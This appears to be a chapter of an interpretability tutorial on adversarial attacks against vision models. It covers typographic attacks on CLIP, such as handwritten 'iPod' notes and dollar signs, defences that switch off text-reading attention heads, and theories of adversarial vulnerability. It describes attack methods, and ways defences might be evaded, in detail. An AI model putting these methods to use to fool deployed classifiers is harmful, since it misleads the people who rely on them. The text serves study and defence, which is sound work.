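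A failed search is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. SNAFUE can find only objects that are in its image collection, and it can miss some of those. The results are useful as a list of combinations to test before relying on the classifier where those combinations occur. They don't measure how likely a mistake is in ordinary use, since few photographs of whales include a baseball.

### Attacks on vision-language models

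These figures are for networks such as InceptionV1, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, and can classify a photograph by finding the closest description. It may also have different spurious associations, so attack success rates on ImageNet classifiers don't reliably predict those on CLIP.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used CLIP's neurons to mass-produce adversarial images. They measured how each neuron affects the output through later attention layers. Each neuron's effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. They could approximate it by a single direction in the space that images and text share, which let them describe it with a short list of words or phrases.

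Many of these lists contained unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers exploited this by generating images that included concepts spuriously associated with the wrong class. This resembles the igloo in the corridor, except that software both interprets the neurons and makes the images. Because a generator draws the whole scene, the object can fit in without the hard edges of a pasted patch.

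Like SNAFUE, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) finds attacks by searching a large set of candidates, here taken from captioned images, for ones that mislead the model. Many of these candidates are not objects. Earlier typographic attacks wrote the name of the wrong class on the picture. The 2025 paper also considers graphical symbols, and text that shares only part of the class name, sounds similar or uses similar-looking characters. A defender who checks images only for class names would miss such symbols and text.

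## Written words that fool CLIP, and how to switch off reading

A typographic attack on CLIP often needs only a piece of paper with the name of the wrong answer on it, while a copy/paste attack requires finding the right object. The typographic attack works because CLIP's image network has learned to read. Researchers have since traced much of that ability to a small number of components that they can switch off.

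### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP uses one network to produce its image vectors and another to produce its text vectors. Its developers trained the two together on pictures from the internet and their captions. Training moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes one description per class, such as "a photo of an apple". If $u$ is the image's vector and $t_k$ is the vector of description $k$, that description gets the probability

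$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau\cos(u,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(u,\,t_j)}}$$

Training also sets the constant $\tau$, which is about 100 in the original models. At that value, a description whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the other's probability, so a small shift towards the wrong description can produce a confident wrong answer.

CLIP probably learned to read because recognising words makes it easier to match pictures to their captions. A caption for a picture of a book cover or a shop front often repeats the words on it.

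### Neurons for a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons near the end of CLIP's image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. For each neuron, they looked at a feature visualisation, and at the pictures and the English words, printed as images, that activated it most. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the printed word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a neuron in the older InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

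The researchers called these neurons multimodal, after similar findings in people. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable and another 18% polysemantic. But looking at single neurons doesn't reveal everything CLIP represents. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP could often recognise when a photograph was taken in San Francisco, even though the team found no neuron for the city. They suspected that a direction or some more complex structure represents it.

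### The apple and the poodle

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name should have some of the same effect as showing the object. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. When Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

Examining the neurons also led to a less obvious attack. One neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated this neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

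The dollar-sign example shows better than the apple how studying the neurons helped. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team found that CLIP used text to classify images. Someone who knew only that CLIP used text this way could have thought of the "iPod" note, but would have been less likely to think of dollar signs.

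In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on a larger scale by printing the name of a wrong class at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. This lowered the accuracy of five publicly available CLIP models, all vision transformers, by 23 to 37 percentage points. The largest model lost the least and the second-largest lost the most, so larger models were not reliably safer.

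In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the same five models answered with the written word on 31% to 46% of the images in RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 attacks, and on 41% to 53% of a smaller set of photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. These rates are high for an attack that needs only pen and paper, but the models often did not answer with the written word.

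### Whether the question is at fault

CLIP can only choose among the descriptions that an engineer provides. Neither "a photo of an apple" nor "a photo of an iPod" fully fits an apple with a note on it that reads "iPod", and someone writing a caption might well mention the iPod. If the options included "an apple with a label that says iPod", CLIP might choose correctly. So the error may be partly due to the engineer's choice of descriptions.

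Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) improves the text prompt and leaves the image network unchanged. It adds an invented word before each class name, and the word's vector is trained on images with misleading text to help CLIP ignore that text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared it with other defences on the five models. On average, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy from 55.1% to 63.6% on RTA-100, and from 57.7% to 70.1% on ImageNet photographs to which an image editor had added neon signs, watermarks and other text.

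The question therefore accounts for some of the errors, but the models still got more than a third of RTA-100 wrong, probably including some images they would have misclassified without any text. An engineer can't type the invented word, so rewording the descriptions by hand may help less.

Asking directly about the object doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues also gave multiple-choice questions to chat models that accept images. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% correctly when the images contained no misleading text, but only 49.9% correctly on the easiest of three image sets with such text.

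### How Dyslexify finds the heads that read

Hufe and colleagues' defence, Dyslexify, changes the image network instead. A vision transformer processes the patches of the image and one extra token, called the summary token (usually written "cls"). Attention heads carry information from the patches to the summary token, and CLIP compares that token's final value with the descriptions. A written word can affect the answer only if information about it reaches the summary token.

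To find where this happens, the researchers trained two linear probes on the summary token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other the written word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and reached over 99% accuracy at the last layer. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while the layers between them, which process each token separately, tended to lower it, so they looked for the fault in the attention heads.

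They then gave each head a score for how much it attends to text. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none, so they knew which patches $M$ it covered. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that the summary token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$ through head $h$, the score is

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in M} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the text. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers containing these heads.

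A head can attend to text without affecting the answer, so Dyslexify tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. It switches off each head together with those already chosen, and measures accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. If accuracy on attacked images doesn't rise, it skips the head. The search stops before accuracy on ordinary images has dropped by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. It chose 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the other models, at most about a tenth of the heads in any model.

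The last step is to ablate the chosen set $C$, but only where its heads write to the summary token:

$$x_{\text{sum}}' = x_{\text{sum}} + \sum_{h \notin C} o_h$$

Here $x_{\text{sum}}$ is the summary token's activation vector before an attention layer, $x_{\text{sum}}'$ is the vector after it, and $o_h$ is what head $h$ would add. The chosen heads still carry information among the patches. Like ablating latents to remove gender bias, this method leaves the model's weights unchanged. But ablating a head removes everything it would have added to the summary token, including anything unrelated to text.

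In a separate test, the researchers left the heads on and varied how much they attended to the patches. The attacks grew stronger as this attention increased and weaker as it decreased, which supports the claim that these heads carry the written word. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also attended strongly to the patches of some ordinary ImageNet photographs. Many of these photographs contained watermarks or copyright tags, like the source tags on the horse photographs.

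### What the repair gains and costs

Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability the models lost by showing them photographed words and having them choose from a short list. The table shows these results and those for the ImageNet photographs, with an arrow between accuracy before and after Dyslexify.

| Model, smallest to largest | Wrong word printed on the photograph | Same, with text blurred instead | Ordinary photographs | Reading words |
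|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The repair also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of attacks written on real notes. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly fell by less than one point, though ViT-L lost 1.7 points on types of aircraft. The ability to read declined much more but did not disappear. ViT-H kept most of it, so other heads must also carry information about words.

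Blurring is a simpler defence, and it did better than Dyslexify on all five models. A text detector finds the words in each image, and a filter blurs them before CLIP processes the image. This changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. Blurring takes extra time for every image, whereas Dyslexify adds none once someone has chosen the heads. Hufe and colleagues report the comparison only for words printed in three common fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting. Even so, an engineer who only wants to stop typographic attacks should try blurring first.

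Dyslexify suits tasks that don't require reading text in the image. Hufe and colleagues applied it to a version of CLIP for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back up to 81.4%.

The researchers did not test Dyslexify against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because nobody can use gradients to optimise written words against it. But an attacker could try thousands of combinations of words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work.

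### Finding the heads without labels

In their two 2026 papers, Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia criticise how Dyslexify ranks heads, because a head may attend strongly to a patch with text and still pass on something other than the word. They also object that the search needs labelled images and becomes noisier as models get deeper.

The criticism of the ranking is reasonable, but Dyslexify also tests each head it considers and selects it only if switching it off helps. A poor ranking is more likely to make it miss useful heads than select the wrong ones. The search stops after ten heads in a row fail the test, so any useful heads further down the list are never tested.

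The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack* also considers what a head passes on. Let $r$ be a direction in the head's output space, and let $V_j$ measure how far the information from patch $j$ points that way. The head's total output along $r$ is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$, where $A_j$ is its attention to patch $j$. If $s_j$ is the raw score from which the head computes $A_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

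This value is large only if the head attends to the patch and the patch contributes more than the attention-weighted average along $r$. The researchers set negative values to zero, then average separately over the patches with text ($a_{\text{text}}$) and the other patches ($a_{\text{other}}$). The direction's score is $a_{\text{text}}/(a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{other}})$, which is near 1 if it depends mainly on text.

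Nobody knows in advance which directions stand for written words, so the researchers draw directions at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. They average the scores and, by default, choose heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. They add the text themselves, so they know where it is and don't need to know what the photographs show. The procedure uses 1,280 images and takes 8 to 46 seconds per model. Dyslexify took over an hour on ViT-B with its full set of images, although Hufe and colleagues say far fewer images would be enough.

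*Label-Free Localization* replaces the random directions with latents from a sparse dictionary, trained with a separate encoder for each head. It can also choose heads without any added text, by using the images that most activate each latent. These images look alike for a mallard latent, but for a printed-text latent they include things as different as books, bottles and posters. The method therefore averages the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each latent's images, and chooses heads whose latents have unusually low averages.

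Both methods then redirect all of the summary token's attention in the chosen heads to the token itself, so that the patches contribute nothing. These are the average accuracies over the five models:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | ImageNet with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix (trained) | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, original results | 81.0% | 68.5% | not tested |
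| Dyslexify, as re-run in the two papers | 81.3% | 66.1% and 67.0% | 71.4% and 72.8% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionary, scored by attribution to text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Dictionary, scored by similarity of images | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

All the defences that switch off heads beat Defense-Prefix on attacked images, even though none of them trains CLIP itself. The new methods beat Dyslexify by a smaller margin, 1.4 to 3.2 points above its original result on RTA-100. They led by more on a small set of sticky-note photographs, but that comparison is less reliable because the two papers report different average accuracies for the undefended models on that set (45.6% and 51.3%).

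Random directions did at least as well as the trained dictionary on these two sets of attacks. In the dictionary paper's tests on two of the models, scoring heads by their attribution to text predicted the effect of switching them off slightly better without a dictionary than with one. The dictionary therefore seems worth training mainly for the score based on similar images. That score worked much worse with a dictionary shared by all heads.

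Liu and colleagues also tested whether switching off randomly chosen heads would help. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by the image-similarity score. On average, switching off a random set changed accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with added text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. This beat the best random set on every model, though by only 0.2 points on the largest.

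### Switching off reading only when there is text

Permanently switching off heads can also harm accuracy on images without text. Liu and colleagues' dictionary paper reduces this cost by deciding separately for each image. It measures the size $\varphi_h(x)$ of what head $h$ adds to the summary token, and switches off the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_h(x) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h} > \theta$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi_h$ on images without text. With heads chosen by image similarity, this reduced the largest model's loss on ordinary photographs from 3.3 points to 0.4. It also gave up some protection, and average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

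This probably does little to preserve useful reading, because a street sign can activate the same heads as an attacker's note. In ViT-B, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, which suggests the heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence removes some legitimate reading, and they leave measuring the loss to future work. They also warn that heavily warped or very faint text might get past it.

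The repair helps chat models much less. These models usually pass all the patch vectors to a language model, so protecting a summary token is not enough. Liu and colleagues instead set the whole output of the chosen heads to zero. With heads chosen by random directions, average accuracy on questions about attacked images rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma-3 12B, and it barely changed for InternVL3.5. In a control on Gemma-3 12B with heads chosen by the dictionary method, switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers helped just as much on two of the three question sets. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that these models use the chosen heads to read text. People also use chat models to read menus, forms and road signs, so removing that ability would do far more harm there than in a classifier of skin lesions.

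## Why small perturbations fool networks

Most adversarial examples contain nothing as visible as the baseball in a copy/paste attack or the note in a typographic one. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 0.7%, although the attack changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (a strength of 8/255). The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps towards a wrong answer and trims the total change after each step to stay within that limit.

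A small perturbation can make a network misclassify an image that looks unchanged to people, so it's not obvious that features can explain the error. One possible explanation is that the network relies on real patterns in the data that people can't see. Another is that its feature directions overlap, so many tiny changes to the image can together activate a feature that isn't present.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

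Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" more broadly than elsewhere in this field, for any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

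It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of photographs, while a faint texture has the value +0.01 or −0.01 and matches it in 99%. Training rewards accuracy and doesn't penalise faintness, so the classifier will rely mostly on the texture. An attacker can then reverse the evidence by changing the texture by 0.02, which nobody would notice. The attack works even though the two features don't overlap and the texture does predict the label.

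### Training on mislabelled images

If attacks work by changing patterns like this texture, the altered images should contain real information about the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a new network on nothing but adversarial examples:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "horse".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a horse.
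3. Label the altered photograph "horse", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong class at random for each photograph. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labelled "horse". They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

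| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, which uses the fixed rule, the visible shape of a dog predicts "horse" throughout the training set, so a network that learned the shape would misclassify clean photographs of dogs. Yet the new network did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, so much of what it learned must have come from the small alterations. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

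Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each labelled photograph, they took an unrelated one and altered it until the two produced nearly the same last-layer activations in a robust network. They gave the altered image the labelled photograph's label, then trained a new network on these images in the usual way. The new network was much harder to fool than an ordinary one, even though it had never trained on attacks.

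Crawford and colleagues found that this protection is limited. In their version, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of strength 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacks. Their analysis suggests that the new network had gone back to using fragile patterns, perhaps because robust features are partly built from them.

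### Leaks and bugs

One objection to the mislabelled-image experiment is that a small alteration can also slightly change a robust feature. An attack towards "cat" may make the ears slightly more cat-like. With random labels, the original ear shapes are unrelated to the labels, so a network can learn from even a slight shift.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. When the training labels were random, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, so some of the original result comes from robust features. (Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure matches the original result for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%.) When the labels followed the fixed rule, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that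 they had designed the fixed rule partly to exclude such leaks. The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result from random labels but not the 43.7% result from the fixed rule.

A stronger objection is that some adversarial examples carry no information about the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fooled one network but not others. Crawford and colleagues did the same by also optimizing the attack to keep the answers of separately trained copies correct. Networks trained on these images reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule.

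Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that fragile patterns explain every attack, so the important question is how common these bugs are when nobody builds them deliberately. Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and measured how much an attack on the original network changed the copies' average prediction. They divided this change by the typical difference in prediction between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack works only on the original network, and a score of 1 means the copies respond as if given an image of the other class.

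Among successful attacks of strength 1/255, 64.3% scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The weakest attacks therefore rely mostly on quirks of one network, while stronger ones change something that all the copies respond to.

### Five features in two dimensions

The second account starts from superposition, as in Elhage and colleagues' small network with five features in two dimensions. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each has length 1. Call them A to E in order, so that A's neighbours are B and E. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i w_i$, and the reading for feature $j$ is

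$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. The dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.309$ for neighbours and $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.809$ for the two features on the far side of the circle. In this example, the network counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading for A | Does the network count A as present? |
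|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | Yes |
| B | 0.309 | No |
| B and E | 0.618 | Yes, wrongly |
| B, E and C | −0.191 | No |

The threshold prevents an error when one neighbour is active, but not when two are. If each feature appears independently in one input in ten, B and E appear together in only one in a hundred, so training does little to prevent the error. An attacker can produce that combination every time. An attacker can also cause the error by removing a feature. In the last row, taking C away from an input that contains B, C and E makes A appear.

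### How many small overlaps add up

Large networks have many more dimensions, so any two features may overlap only slightly, but many more features overlap with the target. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and an attacker can raise each one independently by 0.05. Each feature then adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the target's reading, far below the threshold of 0.5. Together they add 1.0, the same amount as if the target were fully present.

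The attacker gains by spreading the change. Measured as a Euclidean length, the whole change is $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$, the same as turning on one of the 400 features at full strength, which would have raised the reading by only 0.05. In general, $m$ features with overlap $\epsilon$ and a total change of length $B$ give

$$m \cdot \epsilon \cdot \frac{B}{\sqrt{m}} = \epsilon B \sqrt{m}$$

Random changes of the same size would have little effect. If each of the 400 contributions were as likely to be negative as positive, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.05. This could explain why networks tolerate random noise much better than an attack. It could also explain why an attack looks like noise, since it consists of hundreds of unrelated changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the attacker can use the same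 method in every layer, because features wrongly activated in one layer become inputs to the next.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how often features appeared in the data, because networks store more features when each is rarely present. They let an attacker change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length and measured the reconstruction error.

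Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. In that arrangement, each feature overlaps only with its opposite, at −1, so small positive overlaps cannot accumulate. Training on attacks also reduced superposition, and the average overlap was about twice as large in one ordinary network as in its robust counterpart.

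Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence for ResNet-18. They trained SAEs on ordinary and robust versions of the network and found lower reconstruction error in the robust ones for the same number of active latents, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, PGD attacks raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attacks activating many overlapping features, but an SAE trained on normal activations might also activate many latents for any vector unlike its training data.

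In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found that training on attacks doesn't always reduce superposition. They computed each latent's share $p_i$ of total SAE activation and counted effective features as $F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$. If 50 latents share the activation equally, $F$ is 50, and if one latent dominates, $F$ is close to 1. Training on attacks raised $F$ by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features.

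A robust network can therefore have more superposition than a vulnerable one, so more superposition doesn't always make a network more vulnerable. Interference could still explain the vulnerability, because the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number, as the opposite pairs in Gorton and Lewis's experiment show. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues also expect training on attacks to reduce the number of features on hard tasks.

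### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlaps predict which attack works. In their toy task, each class has its own group of input numbers, and the right answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. This rule lets them check that an attack has fooled the network without changing the right answer.

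The network compresses the input $x$ to $h = W_e x$, with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes the logit for class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. An attack $\delta$ that aims to replace class $s$ with class $t$ changes the difference between their logits by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed length of $\delta$, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The network learns roughly the same direction $w_c$ for reading class $c$ as for storing it, so the formula changes the inputs of every class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. The inputs of class $c$ stay unchanged if $w_c is at right angles to both $w_s$ and $w_t$, but when the directions overlap, the attack also changes the inputs of classes unrelated to $s$ or $t$.

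PGD found nearly the same attacks as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the logit difference, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. An independent reproduction in 2026 got similarities of 1.00, and found the same match when there was no superposition and the attacks failed.

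Attack success rates are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. In the reproduction, with two dimensions, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack fell from 100% with two classes to 18.7% with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 97.3% with five classes to 30.1% with twenty. The task contains no faint texture that happens to predict the label, so compression alone was enough to make the networks vulnerable.

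Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each attack, they measured how strongly the change in the pixels pushed towards each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with what the overlaps between the class directions predicted. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the measured and predicted values was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

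Some of this correlation also comes from the architecture, because all the logits are computed from the same narrow layer. Moving a two-dimensional activation vector towards "car" therefore has to change the other logits too. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate than the ten-dimensional one (58.7% compared with 89.3%).

Networks without the narrow layer are closer to those in normal use. When trained with strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, one such network used about 6 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.79. With weak weight decay, it used about 29, and the correlation was 0.14. Overlaps between class directions therefore predict little about attacks on a network with spare dimensions. Overlaps in earlier layers might matter more, but measuring them would require first finding the features with a method such as SAEs. Stevinson and colleagues conclude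 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Why an attack on one network fools another

Attackers often can't see the target network's weights, but they can build an attack on another network and try it on the target. This often works, and both accounts offer a reason.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile patterns. They trained five kinds of network on mislabelled images made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the kinds that did best on clean photographs. This is consistent with the networks learning the same patterns, though five data points are few.

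Stevinson and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. If two arrangements differ only by a rotation, the dot products between feature directions are the same, so the best attack on one network is also the best attack on the other. They varied how tightly the data constrained the arrangement. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The rate was 33% when the inputs of certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, and 98% when the data imposed an order on all the classes.

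The reproduction gave the same ranking but different rates. Stevinson and colleagues describe paired features as settling at right angles to each other, but in the reproduction this happened only when there were enough dimensions. In narrower networks, the paired features moved towards a shared direction.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The overlap account can't easily explain why the faint texture makes a classifier vulnerable, since that example involves no overlap. The texture account has the same difficulty with the toy task, where the network is vulnerable without any faint texture. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, and an attacker would use whichever needed the smaller change.

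The two explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility depends on the data and on the changes an attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, giving a network more dimensions could make it more robust without any change to the data. The network would stay about as vulnerable if fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, because those patterns would still predict the label.

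The mislabelled-image experiment is the hardest result for the superposition account to explain. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also covers a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one, which is a fair description of interference. They argue that a network trained on such mixtures would not do well on clean images. Gorton and Lewis reply that the interfering features are useful too, so a new network can learn from the mixture of features in an attack towards "horse". This explanation could hold if the new network arranges its features similarly, but they did not test it.

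Crawford and colleagues' score also can't show which explanation is right, because an attack that affects the copies too may be changing a fragile pattern in the data or exploiting overlaps that all the copies share.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts in a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Removing fragile features would thus reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to store. But this result was nearly guaranteed because, by a rough calculation, the attacks could change the input by about five times the full strength of a weak feature, enough to erase it completely. Features in photographs may not divide so cleanly into strong and weak.

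### Probing an attacked image

Probes can show which recognisable properties change inside a network during an attack. In one exploratory study, researchers built a fruit and vegetable classifier on CLIP's image network and trained a linear probe for each of several simple concepts at every layer. They then altered a photograph of a lemon step by step until the classifier labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the probe for an oval shape gradually stopped detecting it, and the probe for a sphere began to respond. The sphere probe's output hardly changed in the first layer or in layer 6. When they altered a lemon image to make the classifier label it a banana, the probe for "yellow" stayed the same throughout, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

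The attack seems to have changed features that people can name, and only late in the network. The disagreement between early and late layers might also help detect attacks. However, the study covers only a few images, and the researchers were not sure that their probes measured the intended concepts. A "sphere" probe trained on fruit may partly detect tomatoes and oranges, in which case its response shows only that the network now represents the image as a tomato, which was already clear from the wrong answer. The probe results also don't show which account is right, because an attack could produce a false "sphere" response either by changing a fragile pattern or by adding up many overlaps.

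### Looking for a fault to repair

An engineer can first test the attack on a few copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. If it fails on them, it probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights, and searching the training data for a cue would waste time. The engineer can also make small changes to the attacked image and check whether the network returns to the right answer. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured their attacked images, the network did so for 85.7% of the attacks built not to transfer, but for only 4.5% of ordinary PGD attacks.

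The two kinds of attack also respond to different repairs. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At strength 1/255, it reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not enlarge the change needed to affect the patterns the copies shared, while training on attacks made the required change about four times as large.

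If the attack does transfer because of fragile patterns, the engineer would have found a real fault in the data but might not be able to name it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This is probably too pessimistic for some cues. Nobody can see JPEG settings in a photograph, yet researchers have named them and measured their effect. A texture spread over thousands of pixels, with no known origin, would be much harder to describe.

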